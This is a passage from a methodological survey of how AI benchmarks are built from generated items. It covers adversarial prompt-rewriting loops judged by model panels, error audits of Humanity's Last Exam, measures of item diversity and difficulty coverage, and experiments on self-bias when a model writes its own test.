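Many tasks have no program that can mark them, so builders ask several models whether a failure is real. Khandelwal (2026) wrote 45 seed prompts for *AdversaBench*, 15 each for reasoning, following instructions and using tools, each with a description of correct behaviour and a reference answer. Llama 3.3 70B rewrites the seed, for instance by rephrasing it or adding a misleading detail or a conflicting demand. A much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, answers the rewritten prompt. Three judges (Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 32B) then vote on whether it failed, and GPT-4o-mini decides as "meta-judge" if they disagree. The process repeats until a failure is confirmed or the seed has had five rewrites.

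All 45 seeds ended in a confirmed failure, 38 by a unanimous vote and seven after a split. The loop continues until it confirms a failure or runs out of rewrites, so the 100% counts seeds rather than responses and doesn't show that every apparent failure was real. Khandelwal's tallies for each kind of rewrite are more informative. They add up to 46 rewrites and 30 confirmed failures, which fits an earlier pilot with 30 seeds. About a third of the rewrites produced no confirmed failure, though the tallies don't separate plain successes from responses that one judge failed and the others passed.

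#### High agreement by chance

The judges agreed on most responses, but almost any judges would have. The usual correction for chance is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is how often two judges agree and Pₑ is how often they would agree if each voted at random at its own usual rate. Of the 45 final responses, the Llama judge passed one and GPT-OSS passed three, none of them the same. They therefore agreed on 41 of 45 (91.1%). Random votes at those rates would agree 91.4% of the time, so κ is about −0.03. Khandelwal's own figures, which match the 30-seed pilot, run from −0.05 to −0.11.

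Khandelwal rightly warns that kappa is low, even when agreement is high, whenever nearly all the verdicts are the same. So neither the low kappa nor the high agreement shows whether the judges were careful. Testing that would mean mixing in responses known to be correct and seeing whether the judges passed them, as Cai and colleagues did with programs.

The judges disagreed on none of the reasoning responses, two of the 15 for tool use and five of the 15 for instructions. The vote counts imply that all seven splits were two to one for failure, and the meta-judge agreed with the majority every time. The meta-judge, GPT-4o-mini, also takes over rewriting the prompts after a failed first attempt, so it may have judged some of its own prompts.

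#### Errors that judges share

Suppose each of three judges wrongly confirms 10% of false failures. If their mistakes are independent, all three are wrong together in 0.1% of cases. But if half of each judge's mistakes come from misleading items that fool all three, the panel is unanimously wrong in about 5% of cases, and adding a fourth or fifth judge of the same kind barely lowers that rate. Kim and colleagues found that models do share many errors on multiple-choice questions.

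A shared answer key is an even simpler source of error. All three judges in AdversaBench receive the same description of correct behaviour. Khandelwal wrote it before the prompts were rewritten, and no independent human rater has validated it. If a rewrite adds a demand that changes what a good response would be, the judges may fail a response for following the new prompt.

One published item shows the problem. The seed is a request for a summary "in exactly 3 sentences" together with a detailed explanation. Under the key, the explanation must not break the three-sentence limit, but a reasonable person could take the prompt to mean a three-sentence summary followed by a longer explanation. The rewrite made the conflicting length demands more explicit, and the target wrote several paragraphs. Two judges marked this as a failure, Qwen3 marked it as a pass, and the meta-judge confirmed the failure.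 The target did break the rule in the key, but nobody asked the judges whether the prompt was a fair test of following instructions.

If a stronger model also fails an item, that doesn't show that the item is valid. Khandelwal gave 15 of the successful prompts to Llama 3.3 70B and found, in a preliminary reading, that many made it fail too. He takes this as a sign that the rewrites expose general weaknesses, but prompts with ambiguous or conflicting demands were the most likely to do so, and a stronger model can't satisfy an impossible demand either.

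### Expert audits

Experts can check the question and the answer key as well as the response. The best-documented case is Humanity's Last Exam. People wrote its questions, but the organisers kept only those that leading models failed. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* reports that more than 70,000 attempts to stump the models yielded about 13,000 questions. Reviewers with graduate degrees and the organisers then narrowed these down to 2,500 public questions and a private set. The 550 best questions earned prizes of $500 to $5,000.

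The reviewers checked whether questions followed the guidelines, but the makers didn't expect them to verify every solution in full, because many were too specialised. The reviewers could therefore miss errors in the solutions, where the selection rule had concentrated them.

In 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science, examined the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, it used human review and AI analysis and found that about 29% of the answers were incorrect or misleading in light of the published literature. It released a smaller vetted set of questions, Bio/Chem Gold.

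The makers replied with a review of a biology, chemistry and health subset, and they also report audits of the exam as a whole:

| Review | Questions covered | Share disputed |
|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Biology and chemistry | About 29% |
| Makers, counting any single reviewer's objection | Biology, chemistry and health | 25% |
| Makers, after several reviewers and the author's reply | Biology, chemistry and health | About 18% |
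| Makers, final estimate for the public set | All subjects, from samples of 200 | 15.4% |

Much of the dispute is about what counts as an error. If one reviewer's objection is enough, the makers' own estimate of the error rate is close to FutureHouse's. The estimate drops to 18% when other reviewers and the question's author can respond to the objection.

The makers have some good arguments for the lower figure. In several cases, one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that settled the matter, but others had missed it. Some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible option, but outside reviewers had instead looked for support for an answer in the open literature. Both are mistakes by reviewers, but a single-objection rule counts them as errors in the exam.

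The benchmark's makers defend questions based on contributors' own hands-on research, which outsiders may be unable to find in print. The answers may be correct, but an independent auditor can't confirm them, and the only person who can has a stake in keeping the question. An answer key that nobody else can verify is a defect in a benchmark, even if the key is correct.

In the audits of the whole exam, students from leading US universities fully solved a sample of 200 questions. The organisers, authors and auditors discussed each flagged error until they agreed. The makers then removed or revised questions with similar problems and audited 200 new ones. The 15.4% comes from a sample of that size, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 10% to 20%. The rate also differs between subjects. The two later reviews of the physics questions disagreed even more widely.

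If 15.4% of the answer keys were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 85%, so the top score of 74.2% would leave about 10 points of room for improvement instead of 26. These estimates are rough, because a disputed key may be right and a model's answer may match a wrong one.

#### Corrected versions

After the release, the makers paid for reports of errors and checked each report by hand. They also looked for questions that a model could answer with a search engine but not without one, and removed those whose answers were easy to find. Scale AI says questions from a backup pool replaced some of the removed ones. The makers have announced HLE-Rolling, a version they plan to update regularly with corrections and new questions.

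In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the questions in Humanity's Last Exam and revised faulty ones, using a detailed classification of errors. Deleting the faulty questions instead would leave fewer questions in the subjects where errors are most common. But each corrected version is a different test, so a rise in scores from one version to the next may come from better answer keys rather than better models.

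### Does the harder item test the same ability?

A generated question can have a correct answer key and still be a poor replacement for its seed question. GAIA includes a simple lookup question about a University of Leicester paper on whether Hiccup from *How to Train Your Dragon* could feed his dragon. The question asks for the volume of a fish bag, which the paper calculates. After two rounds, TRACE had turned this lookup question into a calculus problem about the best shape for metal fish containers.

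Guo, Zhou and colleagues present this change of subject as a strength because it makes the tasks more diverse, which is a fair argument for a general test of assistants. But because the subject changed, lower scores on the new version can't show that models are worse at browsing than the old scores suggested. The share of questions that mainly involve images or other media also fell, from 17% of the original benchmark to 5% of the first new round.

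TRACE also seems to have made easy tasks hard without making hard ones harder. GPT-5-Mini's accuracy on tasks derived from GAIA's easiest level fell from 57% to 16% after two rounds. On tasks from the hardest level it rose from 19% to 38%, though the 38% is only three of eight tasks. With all levels combined, the new benchmark is harder for all four models, but the gap between the best and worst shrank from 20 points to 6 (about four questions), which makes the models much harder to tell apart.

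Answer length is an unreliable measure of difficulty, because a model may also write at length when a question is ambiguous or has no solution. Guo, Zhou and colleagues point out that models wrote longer answers to the new tasks, and take this as evidence that the tasks demand more reasoning and aren't merely noisier. But answers don't always get longer when accuracy falls. When the researchers applied TRACE to problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, one small model's accuracy fell from 57% to 49% after two rounds, while its answers became 12% shorter.

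Sometimes handling length is part of the ability being tested. The bugs in BenchMeUp that a repair tool failed to fix needed a median of 25 changed lines, compared with eight for those it fixed. Large repairs are a normal part of programming, so this difficulty belongs in the benchmark. Obscure questions can also be appropriate if the test is meant to measure specialist knowledge. For example, one question in Humanity's Last Exam asks how many paired tendons a certain small bone supports in hummingbirds. Adding such obscure facts would be a bad way to make a reasoning test harder.

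Builders can find out where the difficulty comes from by changing one thing at a time:

- To test for length, pad the seed with harmless text until it is as long as the new item. If scores fall as much as they did on the new item, length explains the drop.
- To test for obscurity, supply the rare fact. If models then succeed, the item was testing recall.
- To test for ambiguity, add a sentence that settles the meaning. If the failures disappear, the wording caused them.

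For this, the builder only has to decide in advance which sources of difficulty the benchmark is meant to include, and doesn't have to define "real" difficulty.

### One question through all the checks

In the new fish question, the solver must find how many kilograms of fish Hiccup can carry in one operation. He uses identical open-topped cylinders, designed as well as possible and made from a total of 5 m² of sheet metal. Each filled container must be within the 80 kg lifting limit, and the solver has to take the mass and volume of the fish from the paper.

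Suppose, to keep the numbers simple, that the fish have the density of water and fill the containers without gaps. An open cylinder holds the most for its metal when its height equals its radius r. It then has a volume of πr³ and uses 3πr² of metal. A container for 80 kg of fish needs 0.816 m², so the metal is enough for 6.13 containers. The answer now depends on how one reads the question:

| Reading | Best design | Fish carried |
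|---|---|---|
| Whole containers, ignoring the weight of the metal | 6 containers of 80 kg | 480 kg |
| Fractions of a container allowed | 6.13 containers of 80 kg | 490 kg |
| Whole containers, counting 1 mm steel towards the limit | 7 containers of 65.5 kg | 459 kg |

With a recorded answer of 490 kg, the question would fail replay if the paper had disappeared from the web or the recorded code gave a different number when run again. Otherwise it would pass, because the code makes the same mistake about fractions of a container each time.

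The setup would fail a test with known answers if the grader accepted "490" but not "490 kg". The test wouldn't show whether 490 is itself correct, because it uses the answer the builder believes to be right.

A solver that hasn't seen the solution might answer 480 every time, and TRACE would then keep the question as a hard one. Only someone who read the solver's answers would notice that its answer was consistently better than the key's.

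Three judges who saw the answer key would probably all mark 480 wrong because it doesn't match. If each had to solve the problem first, they might all reject the key, or they might split between 480 and 459, which would expose the ambiguity. They might also all ignore the weight of the metal without noticing the assumption.

A careful expert would ask what the containers weigh, because the limit applies to filled containers and the question gives neither the metal nor its thickness. The expert would reject the question or repair it by telling solvers to use whole containers and ignore the containers' weight. The answer key would then be 480 kg.

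The repaired question is well posed and has a correct answer key, and it would suit a test of applied mathematics. Someone building a harder test of finding facts on the web should still reject it, because most of the added difficulty comes after the solver has found the paper.

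## Measuring whether generated questions are diverse

A benchmark can pass every validity check and still be poor because its questions are nearly all alike. Rewriting loops make this likely, since a language model that keeps rephrasing its own output soon repeats the same few phrasings. In one example from *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B, always picking the most probable next word, alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a slight two-step pattern of the same kind in English and Chinese texts.

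A loop that asks for a harder text each time doesn't have to stall like this, although one MT-breaker run did in its later rounds. Selecting for difficulty can also reduce diversity. If rare vocabulary reliably defeats the target, keeping only the hardest version of each item will fill the benchmark with rare vocabulary. Such a benchmark covers less of the ability it is meant to test, and low diversity may also increase self-bias.

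### What near-copies are worth

A thousand near-copies of a question reveal little more than one copy does, because a model that answers one correctly will usually answer the rest correctly too. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the standard correction:

effective number of items = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here n is the number of items, m is the average number that share an origin, such as a template or a seed, and ρ is the correlation between a model's scores on items with the same origin. With 1,000 items from one seed and ρ = 0.9, the effective number of items is 1.1. EmergentTTS-Eval has 1,640 items in families of four, so if ρ were 0.5, the effective number would be 656.

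Builders can also base the correction on how correlated the scores are within each family of questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which treat a family as one observation when its scores are perfectly correlated and as separate observations when they are uncorrelated.

Correcting for correlation between questions can greatly reduce the effective sample size. De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *DiagnosticIQ*, used templates to turn 118 expert rules about industrial equipment into thousands of multiple-choice questions. They estimate the correlation between questions from the same rule at 0.896, so 5,180 of the questions provide about as much information as 130 independent ones.

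That figure is probably too low. When they treated each rule as one observation, their confidence intervals became 3.2 times as wide as intervals based on independent questions. Interval width shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so this corresponds to about 5,180 / 3.2² ≈ 500 independent questions. Even so, the loss matters for the ranking, because the four leading models were statistically indistinguishable when each rule counted as one observation.

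### What each measure counts

*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) splits diversity into three parts: how many kinds of item a set contains, how evenly the items are spread across those kinds, and how different the kinds are from each other. Most measures miss at least one of these.

The simplest measure is the share of distinct words, which is the number of different words divided by the total. Paraphrases count as new material under this measure, and the share falls as a set grows because common words recur. Another measure, chrF, compares two texts by their shared sequences of characters. Texts that differ only in a few word endings score as near-copies, but paraphrases still score as different.

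Embeddings, the lists of numbers a model assigns to texts, can catch paraphrases because texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Builders often report the average distance between all pairs of items, but this average barely rises as an already diverse set becomes more diverse. If a set has k equally common kinds of item, with a distance of 0 within each kind and 1 between kinds, the average distance is 1 − 1/k. Going from two kinds to four raises it from 0.5 to 0.75, while going from 50 to 100 raises it only from 0.98 to 0.99.

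A language model can also label each question's topics so that the builder can count them. The count depends on how fine the labels are, and it ignores balance. For example, a set with 97 questions about football and one about each of three other subjects has four topics, the same count as a set split evenly among them. Counting the types of error that the questions lead to is closer to the purpose of a test, but it has the same weaknesses.

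Zouhar and colleagues applied versions of all these measures to their translation texts, using the number of distinct words instead of the share:

| | Original texts | One-shot | One-shot, earlier texts listed | MT-breaker, seedless | MT-breaker, seeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct words | 1,566 | 1,121 | 1,508 | 1,532 | 2,082 |
| Character diversity (chrF) | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
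| Embedding diversity | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Topics | 247 | 126 | 225 | 148 | 262 |
| Error types | 23.5 | 20.8 | 20.7 | 23.0 | 23.8 |

The seedless texts have almost as many distinct words as the originals but only half the embedding diversity and 60% of the topics. They use much rarer words, which hides how often they repeat the same subjects. The number of error types differs little between methods. The labelling prompt suggested 27 types, and even the repetitive one-shot texts led to errors of about 21 types.

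#### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure that estimates how many completely different items a set is worth. The builder chooses a similarity function that gives 1 for identical items and 0 for completely different ones, and enters the similarity of every pair in an n × n table K. If λ₁, …, λₙ are the eigenvalues of K/n, then

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

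The eigenvalues add up to 1 and show how the set's variation is divided among independent directions. For two items with similarity s, they are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2:

| Similarity | Eigenvalues | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.38 |
| 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |

A thousand items that all have a similarity of 0.8 to one another have a Vendi Score of only about 6.6. Unlike average distance, the score doubles when the number of equally common, completely different kinds of item doubles. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) adds variants, some of which are more sensitive to duplicates and others to rare items.

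The Vendi score is only as reliable as its similarity function, and a set of unrelated nonsense questions would score very well. It also differs from the effective number of items in the earlier formula, which depends on models' scores. Two questions that differ by one word can have opposite answers and stump different models, and two that look unrelated may test the same skill.

Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding-based measures of diversity by checking whether each ranked collections of 10,000 items correctly. They varied one aspect of diversity at a time across the collections. On Wikipedia sentences, the average rank correlation with the true order was 0.77 for the Vendi score and 0.88 for Graph Entropy, a measure calculated from a network built on the embeddings. They advise against average distance, whose correlation on real text was about half its correlation on simulated data. However,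 the results for some measures changed with the embedding model, and test questions may behave differently from Wikipedia sentences.

### How alike models write

A question generator that receives the same instruction a thousand times has to vary its own output, which language models do poorly. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a metaphor about time, and collected 50 responses per prompt from each model. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's responses to a prompt was above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a social media page.

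These numbers are less alarming than they look. Jiang and colleagues compare them with responses to unrelated prompts, which have a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed responses from the original study and found that even different ideas typically score 0.70 to 0.72 when they answer the same prompt. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. However, neither study has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one but suspected that most submissions came from language models.

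Counting ideas gives clearer evidence of repetition. Of 750 new metaphors about time from 15 models, 80.5% compared time to a river. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested, so this is close to the worst case. It is also unclear how well repetition in metaphors predicts repetition in exam questions, though Zouhar and colleagues' one-shot texts were similarly repetitive.

### Remedies

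Starting from human-written seeds is the best-documented way to increase diversity. In MT-breaker, seeds doubled embedding diversity but made the texts easier. The method seems to preserve the variety of its seeds more than it adds to it.

Showing the generator its earlier texts and asking for something new worked nearly as well. It raised the embedding diversity of one-shot texts from 0.09 to 0.31 and the number of topics from 126 to 225. The texts again became easier, with translation quality rising by 1.6 points on one scorer and 6.6 on the other. The number of error types stayed the same, so the new topics may not have exposed new weaknesses. The list of earlier texts would also become very long in a benchmark with thousands of items.

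Changing the instruction takes even less effort, but how much it seems to help depends on the measure. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the effective rank of the pooled responses' embeddings, a measure closely related to the Vendi score, rose from 43.7 to 120.2. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. The language model that labelled the ideas couldn't classify about 40% of the new responses, up from 20%, so the count may have missed some new ideas. Even so, a builder who looked only at embeddings could have overestimated the gain in diversity.

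Using several generators might help, but Jiang and colleagues warn that models with similar training may not add much variety. In Schaeffer and colleagues' data, the effective rank under the plain prompt averaged 17.4 for a single model and 43.7 for all 15 together. But the pool had 15 times as many responses, which alone would raise the effective rank. A fair test would compare the pool with 750 responses from one model.

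Builders can also draw attributes such as subject, format and length from a list and put a different combination in each prompt. This guarantees coverage only of what is on the list. Zouhar and colleagues suggest that naming a domain in each prompt could make one-shot texts more varied, but they didn't test it.

*ZenGen* (2026) describes SoMBench, a test of social reasoning that assigns such attributes systematically. The researchers defined 71 kinds of task, such as working out what one person thinks another believes, and varied the question format, the narrator's perspective and the length of the story. They then made harder versions with a rewriting loop. For each seed, a model wrote 15 to 20 new versions of the story, intended to change the answer to one question but not the answers to the others. Several models then answered the questions, and a version scored well if they got the intended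 question wrong and the rest right.

Instead of keeping the four highest-scoring versions, the makers drew four at random, with better odds for higher scores. This is softmax sampling, in which the chance of picking version i is proportional to

exp(scoreᵢ / T)

where T is the temperature. For three versions with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 and T = 0.2, the chances on the first draw are 57%, 35% and 8%. A lower temperature favours the highest score more strongly.

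The makers say they sampled for diversity, but they don't compare the result with a set of the hardest versions, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Sampling among versions of one seed also can't add topics that no seed covers. The finished benchmark has 3,481 items based on 284 scenarios, about 12 per scenario. Even a correlation of 0.1 between items from the same scenario would reduce the benchmark's effective size to about 1,600 items.

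### Spread over difficulty

Questions can cover many subjects and still all be about equally hard. Suppose two models both score 95% on easy questions, but one scores 60% on hard questions and the other 40%. Their overall scores will differ by 2 points if 90% of the questions are easy, and by 10 points if half are.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, examined this in 25 benchmarks. They estimated difficulty with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each item a difficulty b, so that

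chance of a correct answer = 1 / [1 + e^−(θ − b)]

The difficulty b accounts for the strength of the models that fail an item, unlike the share of models that fail it. For most benchmarks, Sun and colleagues estimated b from repeated attempts by 12 open models of very different sizes. They then rescaled each benchmark's difficulties to run from 0 to 1 and looked for gaps between neighbouring items. If a model improves only on questions whose difficulty falls in a gap, its score may not change, however often the builders repeat the test.

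Eight of the 25 benchmarks had a gap covering at least a tenth of the difficulty range. The gaps in AIME24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, are mostly a result of having few items. Its five widest gaps covered 50% of the range, but 30 difficulties drawn uniformly at random would leave about 45% in the five widest gaps. Coverage is more clearly uneven in HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, where the five widest gaps covered 42% of the range, compared with about 13% for the same number of random difficulties.

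To fill such gaps, Sun and colleagues built BenchFill, which works as follows:

1. The system finds the widest gap and aims for its midpoint.
2. It picks the four items closest to that difficulty, and MiniMax-M2.7 rewrites each into four new ones. The prompt includes other nearby items with their difficulties as a guide.
3. The test models answer the new items, and the system estimates each item's difficulty from the models' known abilities.
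4. GPT-5.4 checks the answer keys. Valid items join the pool from which the next round starts.
5. After up to eight rounds, the system proposes the valid item closest to the midpoint, and human experts review it.

Sun and colleagues added three items to each of eight benchmarks and measured the combined width of the three widest gaps:

| | Average reduction | AIME24 | IFEval (following instructions) |
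|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of rewrites, starting items chosen at random | 17.5% | 6.9% | 14.9% |
| BenchFill | 32.7% | 35.6% | 21.1% |
| Three items placed perfectly | 35.1% | 35.6% | 23.4% |

The items missed the intended difficulty by only 0.005 on average. This probably understates the true error, because each item was the closest of up to 128 candidates with noisy difficulty estimates, and fresh attempts would put many of them further from the target. Sun and colleagues also expanded four mathematics benchmarks by 20 to 40 items each, discarding faulty items by hand.

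An even spread of difficulty suits a test that tracks one model through training. It is less useful for ranking a few strong models, because items far below their level don't distinguish between them. BenchFill's items also fall between the easiest and hardest existing ones, so they won't make a benchmark useful again once the best models can answer its hardest questions. And since each new item is derived from an old one of similar difficulty, filling the gaps can add near-copies unless the builder checks for them separately.

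## Experiments that change which model writes the questions

Even a valid and diverse benchmark can favour the model that wrote it. The most direct check is a crossed design, in which every model writes a test and every model takes every test. The results form a square table with each model's score on its own test along the diagonal.

In this invented example, every model gains exactly 6 points on its own test:

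| | Test by A | Test by B | Test by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **91** | 80 | 75 |
| Model B | 75 | **76** | 65 |
| Model C | 65 | 60 | **61** |

The raw scores don't show this. A scores 13.5 points higher on its own test than its average on the other two, B scores 6 points higher and C scores 1.5 points lower, because A happened to write the easiest test and C the hardest. Comparing the models within one test doesn't show it either, since A is the best model and leads on all three.

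The solution is to predict each diagonal score from the rest of the table. On B's test, which neither of them wrote, C trails A by 20 points. A scores 75 on C's test, so C should score 55 there, but it scores 61. In larger tables it is easier to work with averages:

excess = own score − model's average − test's average + overall average

With n models, this recovers (n − 1)/n of a uniform gain, or 4 of the 6 points here, because the models' scores on their own tests also raise the averages.

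In *LLM-as-an-Interviewer* (2024), three models interviewed and graded one another. Llama-3.1-70B gave itself higher scores than the other interviewers gave it, but it also gave the other models higher scores, perhaps because its follow-up questions were easier. The small table of results could easily mislead readers into seeing self-preference.

### Seven models as test writers

The most detailed experiment is in *SILENCER* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025). It tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen-Plus, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B. Each model wrote a mathematics test and a language-understanding test, with answer keys. All seven models took every test, as well as two human-made benchmarks, MATH (competition problems) and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU).

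Because the tests differ in difficulty, Yuan and colleagues compare each model with a group of reference models, in this case the same seven:

R(M | test) = accuracy of M on the test / average accuracy of the reference models on the test

self-bias of M = R(M | M's own test) − R(M | human-made test)

Suppose a model scores 66% on its own test, where the group averages 60%, and 70% on the human-made test, where the group also averages 70%. Its relative performance is 1.10 on the first and 1.00 on the second, so its self-bias is 0.10.

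The average self-bias, as a fraction of the group's accuracy, was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the group averages 60%, these equal about 6 and 3.5 percentage points, respectively.

Some models did worse on nearly all the generated tests than on the human-made ones. Yuan and colleagues suspected that these models had seen the human-made questions in training, and a statistical test for such contamination flagged two models in mathematics and four in language understanding. This makes the self-bias figures for individual models unreliable, but it doesn't affect the average. The seven models serve as one another's reference group, so their relative performances average exactly 1 on every test, including the human-made one. The average self-bias is therefore the average of R on the models' own tests, minus 1.

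However, using ratios can produce a positive self-bias even when the tests differ only in how well they separate the models. Suppose a strong model writes a hard test, on which it scores 60% and a weak model scores 30%. The weak model writes an easy test, on which the strong model scores 90% and the weak one 80%. Their relative performances on their own tests are 1.33 and 0.94, which gives an average self-bias of 0.14. If the stronger models among the seven tended to write harder tests, part of the measured self-bias could have arisen this way.

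#### Wording, topics and wrong keys

Yuan and colleagues then tried to isolate three causes of self-bias by changing one part of a benchmark at a time. To test the effect of wording, they had the model rephrase human-written questions and kept the human answer keys. To test the effect of topics, they had the model write the questions and someone else reword and answer them. To test the effect of wrong answer keys, they kept the human-written questions unchanged and had the model supply the answers.

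| | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Topics | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wrong keys | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Sum of the three | 0.137 | 0.068 |
| Self-bias measured directly | 0.103 | 0.058 |

Wrong answer keys account for 67% of the summed effects in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. These percentages give the relative sizes of the effects, not their shares of the self-bias, because the sum is larger than the self-bias it should explain, by a third in mathematics. The effects may overlap. A model may also make more mistakes when it answers other people's questions than when it writes both question and answer, which would make this experiment exaggerate the effect of wrong keys.

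In the topics experiment, o3-mini, an OpenAI model, reworded and answered the questions because hiring people to do so many was impractical. Any mistakes it made counted as correct answers, and two of the seven tested models were also from OpenAI. The figure for topics is therefore the least certain of the three.

Still, there is a good mathematical reason to expect wrong keys to matter. Yuan and colleagues prove that models on average agree more with answer keys they wrote themselves than with keys from the whole group. Let pᵢ(y) be the probability that model i gives answer y to a question. If it writes the key and later takes the test, the two answers match with probability Σ pᵢ(y)². With T models, the average gain over keys from a randomly chosen member of the group is

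(1 / 2T²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ Σ_y [pᵢ(y) − pⱼ(y)]²

This can't be negative, and it is zero only if all the models answer alike. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and one model gives the first answer 80% of the time while another gives it 30% of the time. On average, the models match their own keys 63% of the time, compared with 50.5% for keys from a random member of the pair. The proof covers only the average, so an individual model that switches between two answers may match a more consistent model's keys better than its own.

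### Four ways to reduce self-bias

Yuan and colleagues propose four remedies, all of which use several generators:

1. Shared topics. Each generator lists features that questions could vary in, such as subject or number of reasoning steps. It then sees every generator's list and merges them before it writes any questions.
2. Swapped wording. A randomly chosen generator rephrases each question without changing its meaning.
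3. Checked keys. All the generators answer each question. The original author reads their answers and reasoning, then decides whether to change its key.
4. Weighted mixing. A program combines the generators' tests into one and gives more weight to those that seem less biased.

The last step weights the generators' tests without using a human-made benchmark to detect bias, because a builder who already had one wouldn't need to generate another. The program starts with equal weights and calculates each model's score on the mixture of tests. It then correlates the scores on each test with those on the mixture, sets new weights in proportion to the correlations, and repeats until the weights stop changing. This favors tests that agree with the majority, so if most generators share a mistake, a test without it could lose weight.

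The next table shows the results for tests generated with BenchMaker, an earlier method by some of the same researchers. The table adds a third task, common-sense reasoning. Each cell gives the self-bias, followed by the correlation between models' scores on the generated test and on a human-made one.

| | Mathematics | Language understanding | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.121 / 0.79 | 0.080 / 0.68 | 0.110 / 0.65 |
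| Shared topics | 0.118 / 0.79 | 0.075 / 0.69 | 0.106 / 0.66 |
| Swapped wording | 0.107 / 0.80 | 0.076 / 0.68 | 0.111 / 0.65 |
| Checked keys | 0.111 / 0.83 | 0.058 / 0.71 | 0.102 / 0.66 |
| All three | 0.100 / 0.84 | 0.052 / 0.71 | 0.093 / 0.66 |
| All three, mixed equally | 0.022 / 0.92 | 0.008 / 0.80 | 0.018 / 0.78 |
| All three, weighted mixing | 0.014 / 0.94 | 0.001 / 0.83 | 0.005 / 0.81 |

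The first three remedies together reduce self-bias by only 15% to 36%, and mixing equal numbers of questions from several models then removes most of the rest. Much of the reduction from mixing is due to dilution. If seven models contribute equally, each writes only a seventh of the questions, which would reduce a self-bias of 0.100 to about 0.014. Yuan and colleagues measured 0.008 with seven generators and 0.031 with three, where dilution alone predicts 0.033. Weighting the tests lowered these figures only slightly, to 0.005 and 0.030.

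Checking the keys had a small effect because it corrected few of them. According to o3-mini, the share of correct keys rose from 87.7% to 89.2%, so checking corrected only about one wrong key in eight. In mathematics, self-bias fell by 8%, roughly as expected if wrong keys cause most of it. Swapping the wording reduced it more, by 11%, although wording had seemed to be the smallest cause.

Across all three tasks and two generation methods, the full set of remedies raised the average correlation with human-made benchmarks from 0.655 to 0.833 and cut self-bias from 0.113 to 0.009. The improved correlation isn't all due to the lower self-bias, because the reference group in these runs could include up to nine models that had written no questions, and combining several tests also averages out each one's quirks. A perfect correlation wouldn't be ideal, since some of the models had probably seen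 the human-made questions.

The whole procedure uses about 30% more tokens than plain generation. Writing more questions is no substitute. When Yuan and colleagues quadrupled the size of the tests, the self-bias of the equal mixture stayed at 0.021, because a systematic advantage doesn't average out as random error does.

### Small gaps between families

In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) had six models write tests in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs, and ten models take them. For the English computer science test, they added Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast as both writers and test-takers. They measured each model family's advantage as its accuracy on its own questions minus its accuracy on other families' questions. On the English computer science test, six of the eight families did better on their own questions, but by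 less than 3 points.

This measure doesn't correct for the difficulty of each family's questions, as Zheng and colleagues themselves warn. They also published the average score of all models on each writer's test, which allows a rough correction:

| Family | Advantage on own questions (points) | How much easier own test was for all models (points) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | +2.6 | +1.5 | +1.1 |
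| Qwen | −3.1 | −4.2 | +1.1 |
| DeepSeek | +0.7 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| Grok | +0.2 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Doubao | +1.5 | +1.3 | +0.2 |
| Gemini | +1.8 | +2.7 | −1.0 |
| Llama | +1.0 | +2.2 | −1.2 |
| Claude | −9.1 | −3.0 | −6.1 |

The correction is approximate, because the averages include each family's own answers and cover only questions that a program could mark, but it brings seven of the eight families within about a point of zero. Qwen's apparent disadvantage disappears because the correction accounts for its test being the hardest.

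Claude is the exception, answering 79% of its own questions correctly, compared with 88% of the other questions. With 243 answers, the standard error is under 3 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The test Claude wrote was harder than average for all the models, but that accounts for only a third of the gap, and the published results don't explain the rest.

### When the writer is also the target

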